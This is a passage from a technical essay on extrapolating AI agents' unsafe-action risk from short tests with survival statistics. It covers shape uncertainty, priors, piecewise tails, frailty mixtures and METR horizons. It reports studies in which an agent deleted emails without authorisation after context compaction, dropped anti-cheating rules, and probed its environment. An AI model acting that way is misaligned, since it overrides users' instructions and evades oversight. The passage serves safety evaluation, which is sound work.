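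The standard-error formula is also less accurate when counts are small, because it treats ln H(T) as normally distributed. With 10 events, the exact interval for k extends further above the estimate than below it. If H(1) is held at 0.01 and k varies between its exact limits, H(100) ranges from 0.09 to 26. Tian and colleagues simulated tests that match the running example almost exactly, with a true shape of 1, a fixed stopping time, 1 percent of items failing and 10 failures expected. They computed 95 percent intervals for the times by which given fractions of items would fail, using standard priors meant to add little information. The share of intervals that contained the true value could be far from 95 percent with 10 expected failures, but was close to it with 35 or more.

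A larger sample does not help if the hazard does not follow a Weibull curve. In the software migration described earlier, the hazard jumps for the last 10 hours. A million one-hour tests would give an estimate of k very close to 1 and a forecast of 63 percent, when the true probability is 95 percent. The interval for k does not include this error because it assumes that the hazard follows a Weibull curve.

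### What a clean record leaves open

If no episode contains an unsafe action, there are no times from which to estimate the shape. The chance of a clean record depends only on H(L), so every value of k fits it equally well. After 1,000 clean hours the 95 percent limit on H(1) is 0.003, as before, but the limit on the long run depends on the value of k that the forecaster chooses:

| Assumed shape k | Upper limit on H(100) | Upper limit on the 100-hour risk | Clean one-hour episodes needed to lower that limit to 1% |
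|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 7% | about 7,500 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 26% | about 30,000 |
| 1.3 | 1.19 | 70% | about 119,000 |

A tester who reports the 26 percent limit without mentioning k has chosen one row of this table.

Kwon (2011), in *The Effect of Shape Parameters in Designing Reliability Qualification Test*, works out which shape value is cautious to assume for tests that a product passes only if no item fails. The answer depends on whether the test is longer or shorter than the life the manufacturer wants to guarantee. In Kwon's example, a machine part has a shape between 1.2 and 1.8. The cautious value is 1.2 if the test lasts almost twice the guaranteed life, and 1.8 if the test is shorter than the guaranteed life. When the two lengths are equal, the shape makes no difference, and Kwon recommends that design for a manufacturer who knows nothing about the shape.

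Agent tests are nearly always much shorter than deployment, so the cautious choice is the largest plausible k. However, it is hard to decide which values are plausible. Raising k from 1.3 to 1.5 increases the limit on the risk from 70 to 95 percent.

### Fixing the shape from past experience

When there are too few failures to estimate the shape k, engineers often assume a value based on earlier failures or the physics of the part, and use the new data only to estimate the scale. *Weibull Analysis Handbook* (Abernethy, Breneman and colleagues, 1983), a guide from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, calls this "Weibayes". If nothing has failed, engineers calculate the scale as if the first failure were about to happen, which gives a lower limit on the scale with at least 63 percent confidence. The handbook describes the method as inferior to an ordinary Weibull analysis but often unavoidable.

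In one of their cases, fifteen in-service failures of a compressor part had given a Weibull shape of about 5 and a scale of 2,132 hours. Pratt & Whitney redesigned the part and ran three of the new ones for 1,600, 2,900 and 3,100 hours without a failure. With the shape fixed at 5, these runs put the new scale above about 3,400 hours at 63 percent confidence. Abernethy and colleagues conclude that the redesigned part is significantly better, though three parts cannot prove that the old fault is gone.

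In the running example, the same method gives a precise answer for any fixed shape k. The only remaining error is in the count of 10, so the answer is uncertain by a factor of 1.86 in each direction, whatever k is.

| Fixed shape k | 95% interval for the 100-hour risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13% to 37% |
| 1 | 42% to 84% |
| 1.3 | 88% to 99.9% |

No two of these intervals overlap, although they come from the same 1,000 episodes. If the assumed shape is wrong by 0.3, the true risk will probably lie outside the stated interval.

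The compressor case was more favourable than this. Two of the three new parts had already run well past 2,132 hours, the scale of the old design, so the tests had covered most of the time span the engineers were assessing. Fixing k does little harm when R is close to 1. At R = 100, an error of 0.1 in k changes the cumulative hazard by a factor of 1.6, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of 4.

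Abernethy and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with the largest and smallest credible shapes. A forecast for agents that uses a fixed k should probably include at least this. A forecast of "22 to 98 percent, for k between 0.7 and 1.3" is less convenient than "63 percent", but it shows the operator where the uncertainty comes from.

### Putting a prior on the shape

A Bayesian analysis replaces the single value of k with a distribution. ReliaWiki's *Bayesian-Weibull Analysis* presents this as an improvement on a fixed shape because the prior can include the variation engineers saw in the past. For example, a forecaster who has seen shapes of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 in earlier systems can use a prior that covers that range instead of fixing k at 1.

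Tian and colleagues show how much a prior on the shape can narrow an interval. They reanalyse data on aircraft-engine bearing cages from the Pratt & Whitney handbook, in which 6 cages had fractured and 1,697 had not. The design required that no more than 10 percent fail by 8,000 hours. Without prior information, the 95 percent interval for the fraction failing by then ran from 2.6 to 99.99 percent. With a prior that placed the shape between 1.5 and 3 with 99 percent probability, the interval ran from 15 to 92 percent. It is still wide, but it lies entirely above 10 percent, so the engineers could conclude that the design had missed its target.

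The rocket motors give a stronger example. The Navy wanted to know what fraction would fail within 20 years of manufacture. A very loose prior on the shape gave an interval from 0.7 to 98 percent, while a prior that mostly confined the shape to between 1 and 5 gave 0.8 to 16 percent. Three failures could not rule out a very high failure fraction on their own, so the lower upper limit came from the prior. That prior had some support, because repeated heating and cooling wears out a motor, so the hazard should rise, and shapes above 5 are unusual in this kind of analysis. Even so, the upper limit depended on the prior when the forecast went past the ages covered by the data. Tian and colleagues compared several loose priors on the shape and found that the results differed little between years 11 and 14, where the data were most informative, but could differ enough to matter beyond year 16.

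An agent forecast with R = 100 extends much further. Suppose the forecaster's prior for k is a normal distribution centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then 95 percent of the prior lies within 0.59 of 1, and 100 to the power 0.59 is about 15. Even if the tests have measured H(1) exactly, the prior alone therefore makes H(100) uncertain by a factor of about 15 in each direction. To reduce that to a factor of 2, the standard deviation would have to be 0.077, so the forecaster would need to know k to within about 0.15 before testing begins.

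With 10 unsafe actions, the prior carries about as much information about k as the data, which give a standard error of 0.32. If both centre on 1, combining them reduces the standard error to 0.22. With the error in the count included, the uncertainty factor is about 8 in each direction, compared with 18.6 from the data alone. The risk then lies between 12 percent and more than 99.9 percent, a range still too wide to be of much use to an operator.

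A clean record leaves the prior on k unchanged. With k fixed at 1, the Jeffreys prior on the hazard gave a 100-hour risk of a little under 5 percent after 1,000 clean hours. Giving k a prior centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises that risk to about 8 percent, because high values of k add more to the average risk than low values subtract. The 95 percent limit of 0.003 on H(1) corresponds to a 100-hour risk limit of 2 percent at the low end of the prior's range for k and 99 percent at the high end.

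Using a flat prior on the shape still requires a judgement. When Tian and colleagues simulated data with only two failures and used flat priors, their software often returned enormous or infinite values, and they could not get stable results. They recommend a prior that at least excludes impossible values.

In the running example, the scale s is 720 hours if k is 0.7, 100 hours if k is 1 and 35 hours if k is 1.3, so a forecaster who revises k must also revise s. Independent priors on k and s ignore this dependence and can give strange results. If s stays at 100 hours, changing k from 0.7 to 1.3 lowers the one-hour risk from 4 percent to 0.25 percent, even though the tests measure that risk directly. Tian and colleagues advise replacing s with an early point on the failure curve that lies within the data. H(L) is the natural choice for agent tests.

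They also pass on a warning that people tend to underestimate their uncertainty, and that one might ask an expert for a 99 percent range and treat it as a 95 percent range. If an expert gives 0.4 to 1.6 as a 99 percent range for k, the implied standard deviation is 0.23. Treating it as a 95 percent range raises the standard deviation to 0.31 and the factor that the prior adds at R = 100 from 8 to 16.

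### Borrowing the shape from earlier models

A forecaster can estimate the shape k for a new AI model from the logs of its predecessors. A developer may have thousands of hours of logs from an older agent, including long runs with enough unsafe actions to measure k well. Without those logs, the forecaster would still have to choose a value, and a default of 1 has less evidence behind it than a value measured on a similar agent. Some of what determines k may also stay the same between models. For example, if the hazard rises because the final stage of a task gives access to live systems, any agent that does that task will reach the same stage.

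However, a part's shape often has a physical cause, such as metal fatigue, that persists after a redesign. Nobody has identified an equivalent for agents, and the models that Bogdanov and colleagues tested had flat hazards, early spikes or double peaks on the same task. A standard deviation of 0.3 between models is therefore not obviously too large. Forecasters also can't simply take a shape from published results on agents' capabilities. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites Weibull fits to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, with shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. But it explains that differences between tasks could produce such values even if the hazard within each task were constant or rising.

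Abernethy and colleagues also warn that a redesign may have introduced a new kind of failure, which a test with a borrowed shape may not detect. This objection applies directly to AI development. For agents, removing an old kind of failure can be enough to cause the problem.

Suppose an older model has two sources of unsafe actions. One operates only in the first hour and contributes 0.009 to the cumulative hazard. The other contributes 0.001 in the first hour and grows with a shape of 1.5, reaching 1.0 by hour 100. The total cumulative hazard is therefore H(1) = 0.01 and H(100) = 1.009. The developer compares short and long runs of this model, sees that the cumulative hazard grows about a hundredfold, and concludes that the shape k is 1. The developer then trains the next model on the failures seen in short tests, which removes the early source completely. The new model has H(1) = 0.001,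 so 1,000 one-hour tests should produce about one unsafe action. Assuming k is still 1, the developer forecasts a risk of about 10 percent over 100 hours, but the true risk is 63 percent, almost the same as the older model's.

Developers tend to fix the failures they find in tests, and short tests reveal the early ones. After such fixes, the remaining unsafe actions will tend to come later, so the true k will be higher than the borrowed one and the forecast will be too low. The size of the effect depends on how much of the old hazard came early, which is a reason to record each kind of unsafe action separately and measure its own shape.

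Testers can check the borrowed shape against the new model's unsafe actions, but the check is weak when there are few of them. With 10 unsafe actions, a test at the 5 percent level rejects a borrowed shape of 1 only if k̂ is below 0.59 or above 2.09. The test would detect the error about one time in four if the true shape were 0.7, and only about one time in ten if it were 1.3, which would raise the 100-hour risk from 63 to 98 percent. Abernethy and colleagues gained some confidence in a bench test of a turbopump because its two failures had the same slope as 38 failures in service. But with two unsafe actions in an agent test, k could be anywhere from about an eighth of the estimate to almost three times it.

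Borrowing a shape from earlier models is easiest to defend when the new model does the same work with the same tools, its training has not targeted the unsafe actions in question, and the deployment run is only a few times longer than the tests. At R = 3, an error of 0.3 in k changes the cumulative hazard by less than 40 percent. At R = 100, it is better to treat a borrowed shape as the centre of a prior that is at least as wide as the differences between earlier models and extends high enough to allow for a hazard that comes later in the run than it did for them.

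## Piecewise hazards and the choice of a tail

A Weibull forecast assumes that the hazard follows one smooth curve throughout a run. Testers can avoid that assumption by dividing the observed period into intervals and estimating a separate constant hazard for each. This piecewise hazard usually describes the test period well, but it does not specify the tail, which is the hazard after the tests end.

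### Fitting one interval at a time

Each interval gets its own constant-hazard estimate, the number of unsafe actions d_j in interval j divided by the exposure E_j there:

λ_j = d_j / E_j.

The cumulative hazard is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the length of its interval.

Suppose the 10 unsafe actions in the running example now come at minutes 2, 4, 7, 10, 14, 18, 23, 28, 47 and 55. Eight fall in the first half-hour and two in the second. The 1,000 episodes give about 500 hours of exposure in each half-hour, so the rate is about 0.016 per hour in the first and 0.004 per hour in the second. H(1) is still 0.01.

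The likelihood is a product with one factor, λ_j to the power d_j times exp(−λ_j E_j), for each interval. These factors have the same form as a Poisson model, and *Capturing Heterogeneous Time‐Variation in Covariate Effects in Non‐Proportional Hazard Regression Models* describes this as the method's main advantage because analysts can use existing regression tools. But each rate appears in only one factor, so events in one interval don't help estimate the rate in another. The tests supply no events and no exposure for hour 2, so the estimated rate there, d_j/E_j, is 0/0.

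*Blended Survival Curves* shows the same contrast in a leukaemia trial. A piecewise hazard with eight intervals fitted four years of data well, but extending it gave unrealistically high survival probabilities. Adding more intervals did not meaningfully improve the fit.

### Continuing the last rate

The usual rule is to assume that the rate in the last interval continues. In the example, this gives

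H(100) = 0.01 + 99 × 0.004 ≈ 0.41,

or a risk of about 33 percent. Assuming one constant hazard for the whole run gives 63 percent. A Weibull curve fitted to the same 10 times has a shape of 0.68 and gives 20 percent, because its hazard keeps falling after hour 1.

The 33 percent estimate depends almost entirely on two events. The exact 95 percent Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the last rate between about 0.0005 and 0.014 per hour and the 100-hour risk between about 6 and 76 percent. Sampling error in the other eight events hardly matters, since they affect only the first half-hour of the forecast.

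The tester also chose the half-hour cut point, and other choices give other forecasts:

| Cut point | Unsafe actions after it | Last rate per hour | 100-hour risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.010 | 63% | 38% to 84% |
| Minute 15 | 5 | 0.0067 | 49% | 20% to 79% |
| Minute 30 | 2 | 0.004 | 33% | 6% to 76% |
| Minute 45 | 2 | 0.008 | 55% | 10% to 94% |
| Minute 56 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% to 99.6% |

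Moving the cut from minute 30 to minute 45 raises the forecast from 33 to 55 percent with the same data, because it removes a quiet 15 minutes from the last interval. A late cut uses the data nearest to the deployment period but leaves few events for estimating a rate. An early cut leaves more events but may include a period when the hazard was still falling.

Goodness of fit often can't settle the choice. *Challenges of modelling approaches for network meta-analysis of time-to-event outcomes* compares cut points at 6 and 12 months in data on melanoma treatments. For one drug combination, the later cut point gave lower survival estimates beyond 12 months. Yet the two models scored almost the same, 612.1 and 610.9, on a measure that balances fit against complexity.

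Analysts can instead set the cut from a hypothesis or estimate it from the data. *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, a study of injuries among factory workers, did both. It drew 400 samples of 10,000 employees each to measure the uncertainty in the estimated cut. Ten unsafe actions are too few for much of a search for the best cut point, so testers should probably fix the cuts before they see the results. Otherwise they could try several cuts and pick almost any forecast in the table.

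Even when the cut is well chosen, the tests provide no evidence that the last rate continues after they end. Hardcastle, Livingstone and Baio (2025), in *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo*, report that continuing the last rate has been controversial in medical forecasting. Critics object that it makes the long-term hazard depend on the model chosen for the observed period and leaves no way to include outside knowledge.

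### Two agents that no short test can tell apart

Two agents can have the same hazard for the first eight hours, 0.016 per hour for half an hour and then 0.004, but differ after that. The first agent stays at 0.004, while the second's hazard changes after hour 8, when its context fills up. The context is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions and the record of its work. When this text approaches a limit, the software running the agent replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent continues without it.

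Let c be the second agent's hourly hazard after hour 8. Its cumulative hazard is

H(100) = 0.01 + 7 × 0.004 + 92c = 0.038 + 92c.

If c is 0.004, the two agents are identical and the risk is 33 percent. If c is 0.04, the risk is 98 percent, and H(100) keeps growing without limit as c increases. If compaction made the agent perfectly safe, the risk would be under 4 percent. Any given result of a one-hour test, or even a seven-hour test, has the same probability for all of these agents.

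Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a jump of this kind in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The software compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. A tester who stopped every session before compaction would have seen no deletions and put the 95 percent upper limit on the share of sessions with deletions at about 3 percent.

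The lost instruction explains much of the jump, though probably not all of it. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that lost it. When the experimenters repeated the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13 in 100. That is still well above zero, so something else about the summary or the prompt to continue may also have mattered.

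Long runs can pass through many compactions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. On average, about one rule was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from its summary, but the hazard could plausibly rise in several steps. The timing of these steps depends on the token count at which the software triggers compaction, so changing that setting between testing and deployment would move them. Across the study's tasks, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run with the trigger at 160,000 tokens, and no more than two at 380,000.

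Task scores may not reveal this problem. For the two models with the largest context windows whose runs regularly triggered compaction, Salle and colleagues found that scores barely changed with the setting. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context.

Medical forecasters usually regard such jumps as unrealistic. *A Systematic Review of Methods to Incorporate External Evidence* criticises methods that switch to outside data at a chosen time because they assume an abrupt change in hazard, which is often clinically implausible. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (2025) connects trial data to later years by assuming that the hazard changes smoothly. That assumption is harder to justify for agents, whose software can remove an instruction between one step and the next.

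Even without jumps, patient data don't determine the tail. Hardcastle and colleagues applied 13 versions of their own and other models to data from 191 colon cancer patients followed for three years. All the models gave an average of about 2.2 or 2.3 years lived within that period, but their estimates of total survival ranged from 3.8 to 6.9 years. In the leukaemia trial, where only 11.5 percent of patients had died, four assumptions about the tail gave estimates from 4.3 to 10.8 years for the control group. Only 1 percent of the agent episodes in the running example contain an unsafe action, so they constrain the tail even less.

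### No coefficient for step 21

The delayed-reward experiment described earlier shows the same gap in a fitted model of agents. Bogdanov and colleagues estimate the hazard h at step t from

ln[h/(1 − h)] = α_t + Xβ.

X describes the experimental conditions and the model under test, and β measures their effects. Each step has its own coefficient α_t, so the baseline hazard can take any shape over the 20 steps. Runs in which the agent never takes the early reward are censored at step 20, so the hazard model has no α₂₁, and 84,540 runs provide no data for estimating it.

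Part of the model might still apply after step 20. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65 compared with acting as an adult. If that ratio persisted, it would give the relative odds at step 21, but not the odds themselves. To forecast as far as step 100, a forecaster would need a rule from outside the model. If the average hazard of steps 2 to 20 continued, about 52 percent of runs would end early by step 100, while the figure would stay at 17.6 percent if the hazard were zero after step 20.

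The announced waiting time makes the tail harder to choose in this experiment. The prompt told agents that the larger reward would come after 20 minutes, with one step per minute. In the two models with a second peak, the hazard rose again in minutes 14 to 19. The rise might reflect how long the agents had waited, in which case it could continue in a longer task, or the approach of the announced end, in which case a longer task might only delay it. Continuing the last rate would assume one of these explanations.

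### Deriving the tail from a mechanism

A forecaster who knows why the hazard changes can derive a tail from that mechanism. Jackson (2023) gives medical examples in *survextrap*, such as adding a disease's hazard to the known death rate of the general population, or assuming that survivors are eventually cured. Jackson warns that extrapolations depend heavily on the chosen formula and are unreliable unless a plausible mechanism supports the formula.

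For agents, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a chain with three states. A clean run has no uncorrected error. A contaminated run contains an error that has not yet caused a failure, such as a false belief about which files are safe to delete. A failed run has gone irreversibly wrong. At each step:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q.
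- A contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.
- A failed run stays failed.

The chain assumes that every failure passes through contamination and that the three probabilities never change, no matter how long the run has lasted or how often it has recovered. Using the chain here also requires treating the first unsafe action as the failure.

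The hazard changes from step to step even though q, r and b are constant. It equals b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. All runs start clean, so the hazard is zero at the first step and qb at the second. It then rises as contaminated runs accumulate and levels off when their share stabilizes.

Wang, Wen and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 as an illustration, not as measurements of any agent. With these values, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Solving the chain for other recovery rates gives this table:

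| Recovery rate r | Hazard per step after levelling off | Risk in 10 steps | Risk in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 5.5% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 4.8% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 4.3% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 3.2% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 0.003 | 2.1% | 23% |

A 10-step test is too short for recovery to have much effect. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 changes the short-run risk by about two percentage points and the long-run risk by more than 50.

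In the chain, continuing the last rate works when the tests last longer than the hazard takes to settle, which is longer when recovery is slow. At r = 0.25 the hazard has almost levelled off by step 10, so continuing it gives a 100-step risk of 35 percent, close to the true 36. At r = 0 the hazard at step 10 is only 0.010, a third of its eventual value, and continuing it gives 62 percent instead of 89.

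Failure times alone would be a poor basis for estimating r, so testers would also need to record when errors enter and when agents correct them. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs in this way. A deviation was flagged in 31 percent of them, but no response fully removed the error. This sample can't be used to estimate r because it excludes runs that recovered and succeeded.

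A mechanism also covers only the changes its designer included. This chain has no compaction, so its hazard cannot jump at hour 8. Adding a jump would require a value for q or b after compaction, which one-hour tests do not provide.

### Reporting one tail or several

The simplest report gives one tail and its interval, in this example 33 percent with a range of 6 to 76. The interval covers sampling error in the last rate but assumes that this rate continues. A fuller report gives several tails with the reason for each:

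| Assumption about hours 2 to 100 | 100-hour risk |
|---|---|
| All the danger is in starting up, so the hazard drops to zero | 1% |
| The hazard keeps falling along the fitted Weibull curve | 20% |
| The last rate continues | 33% |
| The run is a series of one-hour tasks, and the early burst recurs in each | 63% |
| The last rate continues until compaction at hour 8, then rises tenfold | 98% |

Another tail could give a result above or below all of these figures, so they are not upper and lower limits. Their average also depends on which tails are included. Equal weights give 43 percent, but leaving out the tail with the jump at hour 8 lowers the average to 29 percent. An operator who needs one number for a decision can use such an average, as long as the report states the weights and who chose them.

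Another option is to let the hazard vary freely after the data end. Jackson tried this on a five-year trial of head and neck cancer patients. Over 20 years, a constant tail gave an average survival of 5.12 years (interval 4.01 to 6.71), and a freely varying tail gave 5.11 years with a wider interval (3.77 to 7.14). The close agreement between the two estimates did not show that they were right. Adding registry data on similar patients in later years raised the estimate to 5.76 years and narrowed the interval (5.04 to 6.57).

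An operator can sometimes make a decision even when the range of risk estimates is wide. If the operator accepts at most a 0.5 percent risk, the 100-hour run is too risky under every tail in the table, because the first hour alone carries a risk of about 1 percent. If the limit is 10 percent, the run is acceptable only under the first tail, so the operator needs evidence about what happens after hour 1.

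## Why pooled data show a falling hazard

Testers usually run many scenarios, such as tidying an inbox, repairing a database or installing software, and pool the results into a single rate. The pooled hazard may fall, as it does from 0.016 to 0.004 per hour in the piecewise example, because the agent becomes safer as a run goes on. It also falls when some scenarios are riskier than others, because runs in the riskier scenarios tend to have their unsafe actions early and drop out of the count. These two explanations can lead to very different forecasts.

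### A falling hazard that no scenario has

Suppose that in 10 percent of scenarios the agent has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and that in the other 90 percent it never acts unsafely. The chance of an unsafe action in a one-hour episode is

0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.1)) = 0.0095,

or about 1 percent, which matches the 10 unsafe episodes in 1,000. Over 100 hours, nearly every run in a risky scenario contains an unsafe action and no other run does, so the risk is 10 percent. The constant-hazard forecast was 63 percent.

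At any moment the pooled hazard is 0.1 times the share of surviving runs that are in risky scenarios, where a surviving run is one with no unsafe action so far. That share shrinks as the run goes on:

| Hour | Share of surviving runs in risky scenarios | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.0015 |
| 50 | 0.07% | 0.00007 |

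One-hour tests would hardly show the decline. On average, 5.1 of every 10 unsafe actions would come in the first half-hour, compared with 5.0 under a constant hazard. No matter how many such episodes were used, a Weibull curve fitted to them would have a shape of about 0.98 and give a 100-hour forecast of 57 percent, nearly as inaccurate as the constant-hazard forecast. With ten-hour episodes, 62 percent of the unsafe actions would come in the first five hours, so testers with enough data would notice the decline.

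Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted 2000) examines failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. The pooled failure times suggested a falling hazard, but each aeroplane had a constant hazard, at a level that differed between aeroplanes. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time. Each person's risk may be declining, or the group may simply contain some people who have reformed and others who have not. When one group has zero risk, as in the agent example, the model is called a "mover-stayer model", after research on workers who change jobs and workers who never do.

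The pooled hazard can fall even if the hazard in every scenario is rising. For a mixture of two groups, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, derive a condition that amounts to this:

slope of the pooled hazard = average slope − π(1 − π)(h₁ − h₂)².

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hazards in the two groups, π is the share of surviving runs in the first group, and the average is over surviving runs. The last term is the variance of the hazard among those runs. If both hazards are constant, the average slope is zero and the pooled hazard falls whenever they differ. If both hazards rise, the pooled hazard still falls as long as the variance exceeds the average slope. In one of Gurland and Sethuraman's examples, 70 percent of the items have lifetimes that follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1.5, so their hazard rises, and the rest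 have a low constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall while half of the Weibull items are still working.

In agent tests, the pooled hazard can fall at first even while the hazard in most scenarios is rising. Suppose the 10 percent of scenarios with a hazard of 0.1 stay the same, but the hazard in the other 90 percent starts at zero and grows by 0.0002 per hour every hour. The one-hour risk is still about 1 percent. The pooled hazard falls from 0.010 to about 0.005 by hour 16, then climbs to 0.020 by hour 100. Testers with ten-hour episodes would see a clear decline and, if they extrapolated it, would forecast a low long-run risk. The true risk over 100 hours is 67 percent. Vaupel and Yashin similarly point out that a group of machines watched only for a short time can show a steadily falling failure rate although no machine in it is becoming more reliable.

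### What one-hour tests measure about a mixture

Real scenarios do not come in two kinds. The usual way to describe a wider spread is frailty, an unobserved multiplier Z on the hazard. A scenario with Z = 3 has three times the hazard of one with Z = 1 at every point in the run. If the common cumulative hazard is H₀(t), a run in a scenario with frailty Z survives to time t with probability exp(−Z × H₀(t)), and the pooled survival curve is the average of that over scenarios:

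S(t) = E[exp(−Z × H₀(t))].

While H₀(t) is small, the chance of an unsafe action is close to the average Z times H₀(t), so one-hour tests measure little about Z except its average. Over a long run, the spread of Z matters more. The next table assumes a constant hazard within each scenario, an average Z of 1 and a one-hour risk of about 1 percent in every row. The gamma distribution is a standard choice for frailty because it gives the average above a simple formula.

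| Distribution of frailty | Risk over 100 hours | Risk over 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every scenario | 63% | above 99.9% |
| Gamma, variance 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Gamma, variance 9 | 23% | 40% |
| 10 in a tenth of scenarios, 0 in the rest | 10% | 10% |

The last two distributions have the same mean and variance, but their forecasts at 100 hours differ by more than a factor of two. The long-run risk depends on how many scenarios have a hazard close to zero, and a batch of short tests with 10 unsafe actions provides very little information about that number.

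### One long scenario or a hundred short tasks

Whether the low forecast applies depends on what the agent does for 100 hours.

If a whole run stays in one scenario, the decline also applies to that run. In the two-group example, an operator who does not know which kind of scenario the run is in faces a 10 percent risk at the start. After 20 clean hours, the risk over the remaining 80 is 1.5 percent. The risk falls because the clean hours are evidence that the scenario is a harmless one, not because the agent has become safer. That evidence no longer applies if the operator changes the scenario, for example by connecting the agent to a new system.

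That also suggests a test of 50 one-hour runs for an operator who can reproduce the deployment scenario. If the scenario is risky, there is less than a 1 percent chance that all 50 runs would be free of unsafe actions. If all 50 were, the estimated 100-hour risk would fall from 10 percent to under 0.1 percent, provided the hazard within a scenario is constant.

Now let the run pass through 100 unrelated one-hour tasks, each a fresh draw from the same set of scenarios. Every new task has a 10 percent chance of being risky, whatever happened in the previous ones, and the chance of getting through all 100 is

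(1 − 0.0095)¹⁰⁰ = 0.38.

The risk is back to about 62 percent. Most deployments will probably fall somewhere between these two cases:

| How the agent spends 100 hours | Chance of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| One task of 100 hours | 10% |
| Two tasks of 50 hours | 19% |
| Ten tasks of 10 hours | 48% |
| A hundred tasks of 1 hour | 62% |

The case in the last row is the easiest to forecast. If each task is an independent draw and lasts as long as a test episode, the tests measure the risk per task directly, so neither the shape of the hazard nor the spread of frailty matters. The constant-hazard forecast is then nearly right, even though no scenario in the mixture has the average hazard.

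Independence is hard to meet, though, because some sources of frailty stay the same when the task changes, such as the agent's configuration, instructions or permissions. In Jiang and Colditz's experiment, far fewer agents ever probed their environment than independent draws would have produced. Applying the calculation for fresh tasks to those agents would have overstated the risk that a given agent ever probes. The error would be smaller for a fleet of different agents. Each new task must also begin as a fresh test does, which is doubtful when the agent carries over its context from the last task.

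### Ord, Hamilton and the falling hazard

The question of whether agents' hazards fall has come up mainly in work on their capabilities. The data come from METR, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR collects them. The current set has 228 software tasks. METR times human professionals on each task or, for 29 percent of tasks, uses an expert's estimate. It then has each AI system attempt the task several times. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the number of minutes a human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The data do not include how long the agent takes.

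These data concern task failure, not unsafe actions. An agent can fail a task harmlessly or do something forbidden while completing one.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested reading METR's success curve as a survival curve. He wrote that an agent that fails at a constant rate per human-minute would produce roughly the observed results, and its 50 percent horizon would be its half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon would be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard fit the human results less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which a constant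 hazard predicts 6 percent success at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20 percent. Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability could explain this, and he warned in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve and got the shapes mentioned earlier, 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The shape was below 1 for every AI model. Hamilton read this as a falling hazard, meaning that agents that survive the start of a task are less likely to fail later. The hazard falls faster for humans, and Hamilton suggested that they may be better at correcting errors. Hamilton found no relation between the shape and a model's size, and was cautious about all of these results, partly because a task's length and its difficulty are almost the same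 thing in METR's data.

Ord changed his mind the next month. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that he was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI model. He put its typical value for agents at about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter always improves the fit.

The change matters a good deal for high reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, a constant hazard puts the 99 percent horizon at 52 seconds, and a Weibull shape of 0.6 puts it at 3 seconds. Even the Weibull figure depends on the choice of curve. METR fits a log-logistic curve,

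S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets the steepness. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull 99 percent horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic one, and he concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. METR's 50 percent horizons, which lie where the data are densest, already have error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, according to a note by METR (2026).

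Using the shape of 0.6 as a default for safety forecasts would lower the 100-hour risk in the running example from 63 to 15 percent. Doing so would treat failures as if they were unsafe actions, and it would also assume that the shape describes what happens within a task.

### One outcome per task

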